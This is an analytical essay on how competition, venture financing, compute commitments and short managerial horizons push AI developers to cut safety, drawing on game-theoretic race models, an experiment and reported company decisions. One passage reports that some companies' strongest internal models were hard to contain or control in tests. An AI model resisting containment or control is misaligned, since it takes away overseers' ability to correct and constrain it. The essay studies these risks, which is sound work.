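The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied the same choice as a tradeoff between safety and performance, mostly for countries. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private in their model, unless a small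 advantage is enough to decide the race. They also find that a race is more dangerous when safety depends more on the eventual loser.

Another of Trager's papers, *The IAEA Solution*, considers a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar deal to countries without nuclear weapons. When the reward for being ahead is high, the deal can work only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

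### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most developed treatment of how the number of firms affects the danger. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but slows the firm down. Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

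If the industry has a fixed amount of computing power and staff, dividing it among more firms leads them to devote a larger share of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

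The n-firm example produces a critical number too if a disaster costs every firm something. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion and an accident by the winner also costs each firm D, whether or not it won. Writing d for D divided by the prize, the same derivation gives

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nd)

and each firm's expected gain becomes negative once n is larger than 2 + 1/d. If D is also $1 trillion, the critical number is three:

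| Number of firms if this one takes part | Share of resources in speed | Expected gain from taking part ($ billion) | Expected gain from staying out ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −200 |
| 4 | 27% | −91 | −250 |
| 5 | 29% | −143 | −273 |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that drops out loses $250 billion on average, compared with $91 billion if it stays in. The table also shows that fear of a shared disaster makes firms more careful. Two firms put 20 percent of their resources into speed, compared with 33 percent when they would lose only the prize in an accident. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a different kind of model to explain why the United States and China are both accelerating despite the danger. Each would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it was the one racing, so the danger doesn't affect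 its choice about whether to race.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives, but above that number it raises the risk. A likely reason is that extra resources magnify whatever firms already expect from AGI. Firms that expect a gain have more to protect and can put more into both safety and speed. If firms expect a loss, richer rivals bring that loss closer, and a firm can offset it only by trying harder to win. The huge sums AI companies are committing to computing could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous. Nobody knows which side of the critical number the industry is on, because that depends on how much developers think they would lose in a catastrophe.

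Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race between two rivals can be more dangerous than a race among more. In the model, each firm chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the firm with the loosest ones. With more firms, each is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions slightly, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. Two rivals are the worst case if a firm values winning no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If it values winning much more, a third rival can increase the danger.

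### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Developers would go too fast even without a prize for coming first, because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of this shared risk. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

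Removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap between a 75 percent and a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, even if each company still ignores the risk it imposes on the others. The contest accounts for less of the gap if companies' disregard for that risk is removed first. Its average share over the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

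These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed a strong contest rather than measuring one, setting its strength so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The results do suggest that a larger safety budget can't fully make up for speed. If every company had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, five times the starting share, but could go as fast as it liked, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 54 percent.

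### An experiment with people

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played the role of companies in a technology race. In each round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

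Each point was worth 2 pence. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who chose Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

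In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against someone who always chose Safe would win the race and could expect about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

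In analyses not planned in advance, players were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The opponent's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds in a version of the analysis without interactions between the factors.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everybody.

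A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had AI models play the same kind of race and found that the models used more extreme strategies than people did.

### What developers have done under pressure

If the race models are right, companies with close rivals can be expected to shorten their safety tests, and OpenAI reportedly did. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models instead of the months they used to get. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which could justify some of the reduction. Trout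 says AI companies generally put off dealing with catastrophic risks, and blames competition for "a race to the bottom."

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 shows how quickly a rival can change a company's priorities. Shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health. The episode is good evidence of competitive pressure, but the postponed projects were commercial, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spent less on safety.

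Companies have also made their safety promises depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that if a rival was already endangering the world, lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would add little risk. That may be true of one company, but if every developer reasons this way, the whole industry ends up with weaker safeguards.

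In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, Time reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." The new policy committed Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

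Soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to give way in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

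Competing developers do sometimes slow a release for safety reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Days later Anthropic, its closest rival, said its own most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay was short, and by early September it was preparing a broad release that reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

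Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the race. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using it "heavily" for coding and generating data, both of which can help build the next model.

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in company tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

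The Axios report shows that employees are afraid, but not that competition is why their companies continue. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The researcher added that more senior employees were more concerned.

Developers' calls for regulation also fit the models. In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of AI models that fail safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that would like to slow down but fears being overtaken has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. However, a leading company might also want rules that make it harder for newcomers to catch up, so such calls are weak evidence of its motives.

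### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the race as a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this description and disagrees with writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful."

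Which side is right depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two firms can share a $1 trillion prize safely if both go slowly, for $500 billion each. If either races, there is a probability q of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each firm another $1 trillion. Without a disaster, a firm that races alone takes the whole prize, and two racing firms split it. Against a slow rival, racing is worth

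1,000(1 − q) − 1,000q

in billions of dollars. This is more than $500 billion only if q is below 25 percent. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each firm prefers to go slowly as long as the other does, though it would still race if the other raced. Game theorists call this an assurance game or trust dilemma. In such a game, firms don't need to sacrifice their own interests to avoid a race. They only need good reason to believe that the other side will hold back.

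If Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe is right, these two firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the disaster cost each firm $5 trillion, the threshold for a trust dilemma would fall to about 8 percent, and the firms would be in that instead. People who run AI companies may value their own lives and everyone else's highly enough for this change to matter, even if their shareholders' losses are limited.

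In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when two firms can adjust their speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. At low levels of risk, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing at full speed no matter what is no longer a stable outcome, because a firm that pauses can rely partly on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

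In the simplest version of this model, the risk of disaster doesn't grow as AI gets further ahead of safety. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they kept pace with safety. Both firms then gain from racing only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the annual risk of disaster. Even when they don't gain, a race may be hard to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities in powerful internal models until release, because a firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before its rival notices.

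*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. A developer that lets someone else discover the problems with a new kind of product avoids the cost of finding them.

A large lead should also permit more caution. In Armstrong's model, a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader may pause until safety or its rival catches up. Anthropic's February policy similarly promised a delay only if the company was ahead. In September, Amodei called for slowing the pace at which AI improves. Karpf, a critic of the proposal, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. That is a reason to question its motives, but the two models also predict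 restraint from a leader. Leads at the frontier have been short, however. Google's Gemini 3 put OpenAI on the defensive in late 2025, less than a year before Karpf judged Anthropic to be ahead of both companies.

A leader might also raise its rivals' standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" by getting companies to compete on safety. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. Government pressure before the AI summits of 2023 and 2024 probably contributed, so it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves. The same companies later added exceptions that depend on what rivals do, so weaker standards may spread as easily as stronger ones.

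It is uncertain how far rivals would follow a company that slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that covered everyone. Anthropic's proposals have moved toward such a rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a legal speed limit among the principles Amodei proposed in November, alongside steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

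## Payoffs that reward risk in venture financing and winner-take-all markets

The race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker that weighs everything it could win against everything it could lose. But developers belong to shareholders and venture funds and pay their staff partly in shares, and many of these investors and employees gain more from a large success than they lose from a failure. Economists call this a convex payoff, and someone who has one may prefer a risky plan to a safe plan that is worth more on average.

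### How debt rewards a gamble

Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why borrowing can reward a firm's shareholders for taking risks. Lenders are owed a fixed amount. Shareholders keep whatever the firm earns above that, and if the firm can't repay, shareholders lose only what they invested.

A firm that owes 50 might have to choose between a careful plan that yields 60 for certain and a fast plan that yields 120 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing.

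| | Careful plan | Fast plan (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Shareholders receive | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| Total | 60 | 48 | −12 |

The fast plan costs the lenders 30. Shareholders gain 18 of this, and the other 12 is lost because the fast plan is worth less than the careful one. Shareholders would choose the fast plan even if it had only a 15 percent chance of success, although it is worth more than the careful plan only if that chance is above 50 percent. At the original 40 percent chance, they would choose the careful plan if the firm owed less than 20.

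The shareholders are like holders of a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. When the debt falls due, they can in effect buy the firm from its lenders by repaying the 50, or they can walk away. An option gains value as the range of possible outcomes widens, because its holder gains from bigger successes but doesn't bear the added losses from worse failures. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

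Debt can also discourage precautions. Suppose the firm has chosen the fast plan, and its shareholders could pay 5 to raise the chance of success from 40 to 45 percent. The precaution is worth 6 in total, but the shareholders won't pay for it because they would get only 3.5 and the lenders would get the rest. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with the general point that debt can make a firm turn down profitable investments.

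If we ignore interest, lenders who expect the owner to choose the fast plan would pay only 20 for the firm's promise of 50, because that is what the promise is worth under that plan. The owner then ends up with 48 in total instead of 60, and so has a reason to find a way to commit to the careful plan. Lenders can write restrictions into the loan, but Jensen and Meckling think that lenders would practically have to manage the firm to protect themselves completely.

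Strangers whom an AI system might harm have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it more for taking risks or forbid it to take them, as lenders can. When a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, its victims bear the rest of the loss, like lenders who aren't fully repaid, even though they never agreed to take that risk.

### Why venture funds want the largest outcome

Venture capital funds use money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments to buy stakes in young companies. Most of their profit comes from a few of these companies. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, used records from Horsley Bridge, which had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. In these records, about 6 percent of the funds' investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. The best funds lost money on individual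 investments more often than good funds did, but their big winners returned almost 70 times the amount invested, compared with about 20 times at good funds.

AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups, estimated that early-stage returns follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.3, which means that a return ten times larger is about 20 times rarer. If every investment followed that curve, the top 6 percent would produce about 52 percent of total returns.

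Returns also differ widely between funds. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) reports that among funds started in 2019, the 90th-percentile fund had reached 3 times its investors' money and the 75th-percentile fund 1.9 times. Cambridge Associates' *How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?*, which is sometimes used as evidence against extreme concentration, shows only that there are more than ten big winners a year. It studied each year's 100 most profitable investments and found that those outside the top 10 still returned 8.5 times their cost.

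A venture fund that invests equally in twenty companies triples its money if one returns 60 times the amount invested in it and the other nineteen return nothing. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that funds therefore press every company to pursue the largest possible outcome. It cites a venture investor who described venture capital as fuel for very fast growth, which some founders don't want. Start-ups may skip vetting new staff, release unfinished products or neglect legal compliance to grow faster.

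Anthropic was such a winner. In April 2024 one of its investors, Bessemer, warned in a memo that it could lose some or all of its money. By June 2026 Anthropic's success had helped another investor, Menlo Ventures, raise $3 billion, the most in Menlo's 50-year history (Dina, 2026, *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*). When Anthropic listed on the stock market that November, Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of its shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

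A fund that spreads its money widely can reasonably back a company that will probably fail. If the average return is high enough, the bet is good for the fund and may be good for society. It becomes a problem when failure also harms people outside the deal. Broughman and Wansley conclude that society bears some of the risk that venture investors and founders agree to take, and gets nothing for it.

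Fund managers' pay can make a bad bet attractive to them. They typically receive 20 percent of a fund's profits and bear none of its losses. If a $100 million fund owned only one company, a plan that tripled the money for certain would earn the managers $40 million. A plan with a 5 percent chance of returning 50 times the money, and otherwise nothing, would earn them $49 million on average, even though the fund would return $50 million less on average. The effect is weaker in a fund with twenty companies, because losses on some companies offset gains on others and reduce the profit the managers share.

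### Liquidation preferences and share options

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which lets them recover their investment before founders and staff receive anything from a sale of the company. If investors put in $50 million for half of a company that later sells for $60 million, they take $50 million and leave $10 million for everyone else. If it sells for $120 million, they do better by giving up the preference and taking half, which leaves $60 million.

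In the earlier example, founders and staff would get $10 million from the careful plan and an average of $24 million from the fast one, while investors would get $50 million from the careful plan and an average of $24 million from the fast one. In this case the preference makes founders want to gamble when investors would rather they didn't. Broughman and Wansley think investors accept this because it pushes founders toward high-risk strategies that can produce a huge winner. Other scholars see the preference mainly as a test of founders' confidence, since only founders who expect to succeed would agree to be paid last.

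Staff share options also reward risk. An employee with an option to buy a share for $50 gains $10 if the share is worth $60 and $70 if it is worth $120, but is no worse off if it is worth zero than if it is worth $40. Employees who own shares outright lose money whenever the price falls, so options reward risk more strongly than shares do.

Preferred shares usually become ordinary shares when a company lists, which removes the incentive the preference gave founders to take risks. Venture investors have also lost much of their formal power over start-ups. Broughman and Wansley cite evidence that the share of boards investors controlled after a company's first major funding round fell from 37 percent in 2002 to 10 percent in 2017. Investors may now influence risk-taking more by choosing which founders to back than by telling them what to do.

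### Whether one AI company will take most of the market

A company with no debt or venture investors can still have a convex payoff. Suppose the market leader earns 100, the second company earns 10 and the others earn nothing. A developer that is sure of second place would rather gamble on a 25 percent chance of first place and a 75 percent chance of failure, because the gamble is worth 25 on average. If the leader earned 60 and the second company 40, the same gamble would be worth only 15, and the developer would keep second place. Developers therefore have less reason to gamble in a market that several companies can share.

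Scale could favour a single winner in AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Serving twice as many customers with the same models would have raised the total from $12.1 billion to about $14.5 billion, but lowered the cost per customer by 40 percent. A company with more users can also collect more data on where its models fail and use it to improve them.

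AI that speeds up AI research could matter even more. If it makes research four times as fast, a company that reaches this point three months before its rivals can do a year's worth of ordinary research in that time. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, the company makes this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

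So far the market doesn't look winner-take-all. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's share of businesses' spending on language models had risen from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic's success, and the figures are a year old, but they suggest that a company can lose the lead within two years. Anthropic's revenue also grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even though its models compared less well with OpenAI's during that quarter, whereas in a winner-take-all market a company that fell behind would lose customers.

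Customers can also switch easily. Kahn notes that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make switching harder.

Prices are less clear evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 68 cents a year earlier, according to Dina. One wouldn't expect that improvement if competition had forced prices down to cost. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes an earlier improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. Using the same chips more fully would raise this figure even if Anthropic had no power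 over prices, and the company warns investors that it may have to cut prices.

Investors in AI companies are paying for the chance of very large returns. Trout calculated that OpenAI's valuation in mid-2025 was about 75 times its previous year's revenue, and that Elon Musk's xAI was valued at about 800 times. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. These valuations don't prove that investors expect a single winner, because the whole market could grow enormously. One venture investor told CNBC that he hoped at least six AI companies would go public at valuations above $10 billion each in late 2027.

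However, a developer's behaviour also depends on the market it expects. If its leaders think self-improving research will soon make a small lead permanent, they already have the incentives of a winner-take-all race, even while customers move freely between companies.

### Whether computing commitments act like debt

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put the total at $900.9 billion as of the November 10 amendment, including leases and some other spending. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

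Much of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing resembles debt, because it must pay even if it doesn't use the computing. The first year's bill is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

The commitments differ from debt in other ways. Anthropic gets computing for each payment, and a supplier that lost Anthropic as a customer could sell the capacity to someone else. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total at the time, nearly a quarter, was subject to conditions or termination rights.

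Anthropic also has plenty of cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares to suppliers and other companies. With its existing cash, that makes almost $250 billion, rather than the $200 billion that earlier figures implied. This would cover the first year's bill three and a half times, so Anthropic is far from the position of the firm that owes 50 and can count on only 60. Amodei has said the company plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can pay its bills even if demand disappoints.

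The commitments probably affect safety more by making delay expensive. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent on computing, about 58 cents of each dollar of sales goes to computing. A developer that could cancel computing it didn't need would lose about 42 cents for each dollar of sales it gave up to a safety delay. A developer that had to pay for the computing anyway would lose the whole dollar, more than twice as much. But it could use the idle chips for safety tests at almost no extra cost, which would recover part of the loss.

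Suppliers' claims could also lower L, the developer's loss in the running model. If a catastrophe destroyed the standard developer's $500 billion of value and $200 billion of that loss fell on suppliers and lenders, its shareholders would lose $300 billion and would want to spend $1.1 billion on safety instead of $1.6 billion.

A supplier that foresaw this could demand stricter safety as a condition of its contract, as a lender might. But some suppliers also own shares in the developer. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and has offered to finance some of Anthropic's payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. A lender that owns shares also gains if a gamble succeeds, so it has less reason to prevent one, though Broadcom owns less than a thousandth of Anthropic.

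### How financing selects optimists

People who think frontier AI is too risky are less likely to start companies that build it. Fundraising selects further for optimism. Funds prefer a founder who promises an enormous outcome to one who expects long delays for testing, and a confident founder is more willing to accept pay that depends on success. Broughman and Wansley say that funds look for founders who tolerate risk. Trout adds the "winner's curse," in which several investors estimate a start-up's value and the one who pays the most is likely to have overestimated it.

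Optimism lowers safety spending even when founders are not selfish. In the running model, a founder who thought catastrophe was a quarter as likely as it really is would believe that about $0.2 billion was enough.

The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger of payoffs that reward risk. Even when several developers all mean well, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them, because one developer's misjudgement is enough to release a dangerous model.

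Suppose releasing a model would do a net harm of 1. Each developer estimates the effect honestly, but with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if it estimates a net benefit. A single developer would mistakenly release the model 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. If the five developers followed a majority vote, the chance of release would fall to 3 percent.

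Each of the five could also correct for the problem on its own by releasing the model only if it estimated a benefit of at least 0.8. The chance of a harmful release would then return to 16 percent. A developer that knew its rivals had examined a similar model and chosen not to release it should be even more cautious, because their decisions are evidence that its own estimate is too high.

The calculation overstates the danger if developers make the same mistakes. They read much of the same research and hire from each other, so their errors aren't independent. If all five made the same error, the chance would fall back to 16 percent, but a vote wouldn't reduce it further. The opposite danger arises when any one of several cautious actors can block a useful step, because the most pessimistic then decides for everyone.

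Founders of AI companies may be optimistic about themselves even if, like Amodei, they think the risk from the technology is high. If every founder believes their own company will be more careful than the others, they can't all be right, but each has a reason to join the race.

### Reasons for founders and companies to be careful

Founders have much of their wealth in one company, which should make them more careful than their investors. For example, a founder with $10 million in the bank who values every doubling of wealth equally might choose between a careful plan that adds $100 million for certain and a fast plan with a 10 percent chance of adding $2 billion. The founder would prefer the careful plan, which is worth about 3.5 doublings compared with 0.8 for the fast plan, even though the fast plan's average payoff is twice as large.

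Broughman and Wansley's argument starts from this reluctance. They think venture investors overcome it by letting founders sell some of their shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles and find a soft landing if it fails. Cash from early sales can change a founder's choice. If the same founder already had $1 billion in the bank, the careful plan would be worth 0.14 doublings and the fast plan 0.16, so the founder would take the gamble.

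Anthropic's early staff have sold $25 billion of stock, according to Dina. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes "enormous fortunes" for the company's seven cofounders. These shareholders still have a great deal to lose if the stock falls, but those who have sold enough no longer risk financial ruin. Concern for their reputations may restrain them more. A founder can recover from a failed start-up, and venture investors rarely criticise founders in public, but people would be unlikely to forgive someone responsible for a catastrophe.

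Success can also make a company more careful. If the firm in the first example grew until its careful plan yielded 300 and its fast plan had a 40 percent chance of yielding 600, while its debt stayed at 50, shareholders would get 250 from the careful plan and an average of 220 from the fast one. They would now choose the careful plan, although the gamble is as bad as before relative to the firm's size. Anthropic ended its first week of trading worth $1.6 trillion, so its shareholders have far more to lose than when the company was young.

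That helps less against a catastrophe that would cost many times what the company is worth. A high share price can also depend on rapid growth. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent if its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) fell from about 44 percent to below 35 percent. Managers who fear such a drop may think slowing down is the riskier choice.

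Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have mostly paid for AI with profits from their other businesses. They have no venture investors who need a single huge winner, and a disaster could damage everything else they own. If venture financing were the main reason AI developers rush, one would expect these companies to be clearly more careful than the start-ups. Google has not always been more careful, since in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety documentation.

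## Short horizons from cash burn, fundraising and executive tenure

Google's shareholders don't need a single huge winner, but they depend on managers who may have left by the time a safety programme brings benefits. People with a short horizon give less weight to costs and benefits beyond the next few months or years than the firm's long-run owners would. This discourages safety work in particular, because a developer pays for it now and may avoid the harm only years later.

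### A programme that outlasts the manager

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion now on a safety programme that lowers its expected losses by $0.25 billion a year from year 3 to year 12. Owners who discount the future at 8 percent a year value the saving in year t at $0.25 billion/1.08^t. Over the ten years, these savings add up to $1.44 billion, so the owners would want the programme.

Now suppose the decision belongs to a manager whose pay rises and falls with the firm's profits, and who has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year. The chance of still being there in year t is 0.75^t. If the manager ignores whatever happens after leaving, the programme is worth

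0.25 × [(0.75/1.08)^3 + … + (0.75/1.08)^12] = 0.27

in billions of dollars. The manager would turn it down.

| Chance of leaving each year | Average stay | Value of the programme to the manager ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.44 |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.73 |
| 25% | 4 years | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.05 |

A manager would have to expect to stay for about 19 years before the programme looked worth its cost.

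Paying managers in shares could solve this if investors could tell a good safety programme from a waste of money. The company's value would then rise by $0.44 billion as soon as the programme was announced, and a manager with shares could leave the next day with a gain.

### Why managers try to please a market they can't fool

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that managers who own shares may still neglect the long run, even if investors are rational. In the model, part of a firm's earnings each year is lasting and part is luck, and investors see only the total. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by b by skipping useful investments, which lowers next year's earnings by c(b). The first dollar costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return investors require. Each further dollar costs more, because managers skip the least profitable investments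 first. Long-run owners would want b to be zero.

Managers sell a fraction π of their shares each year, so they also care about today's price. When investors see an extra dollar of earnings, they raise their forecast for every later year by α dollars, which raises the value of the firm by α/r. Managers therefore increase b until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

The lowest return managers will accept on an investment that outsiders can't see is c′(b) − 1. If managers never sell shares, that minimum is r, as owners would want. If r is 8 percent and π and α are both 10 percent, the minimum is 35 percent, so managers would reject a hidden safety project that returned 30 percent a year.

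Investors know that managers inflate reported earnings, so they subtract the amount they expect. They would subtract it from an honest manager's earnings too, so a manager who stopped inflating them would seem to have had a bad year. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The model applies to spending that outsiders can't separate from ordinary running costs. Outsiders can easily see a new factory, so managers are less likely to forgo building one. Much safety work is harder to see, because investors can't easily tell whether another month of testing would have found anything, and developers publish little about what they spend on safety.

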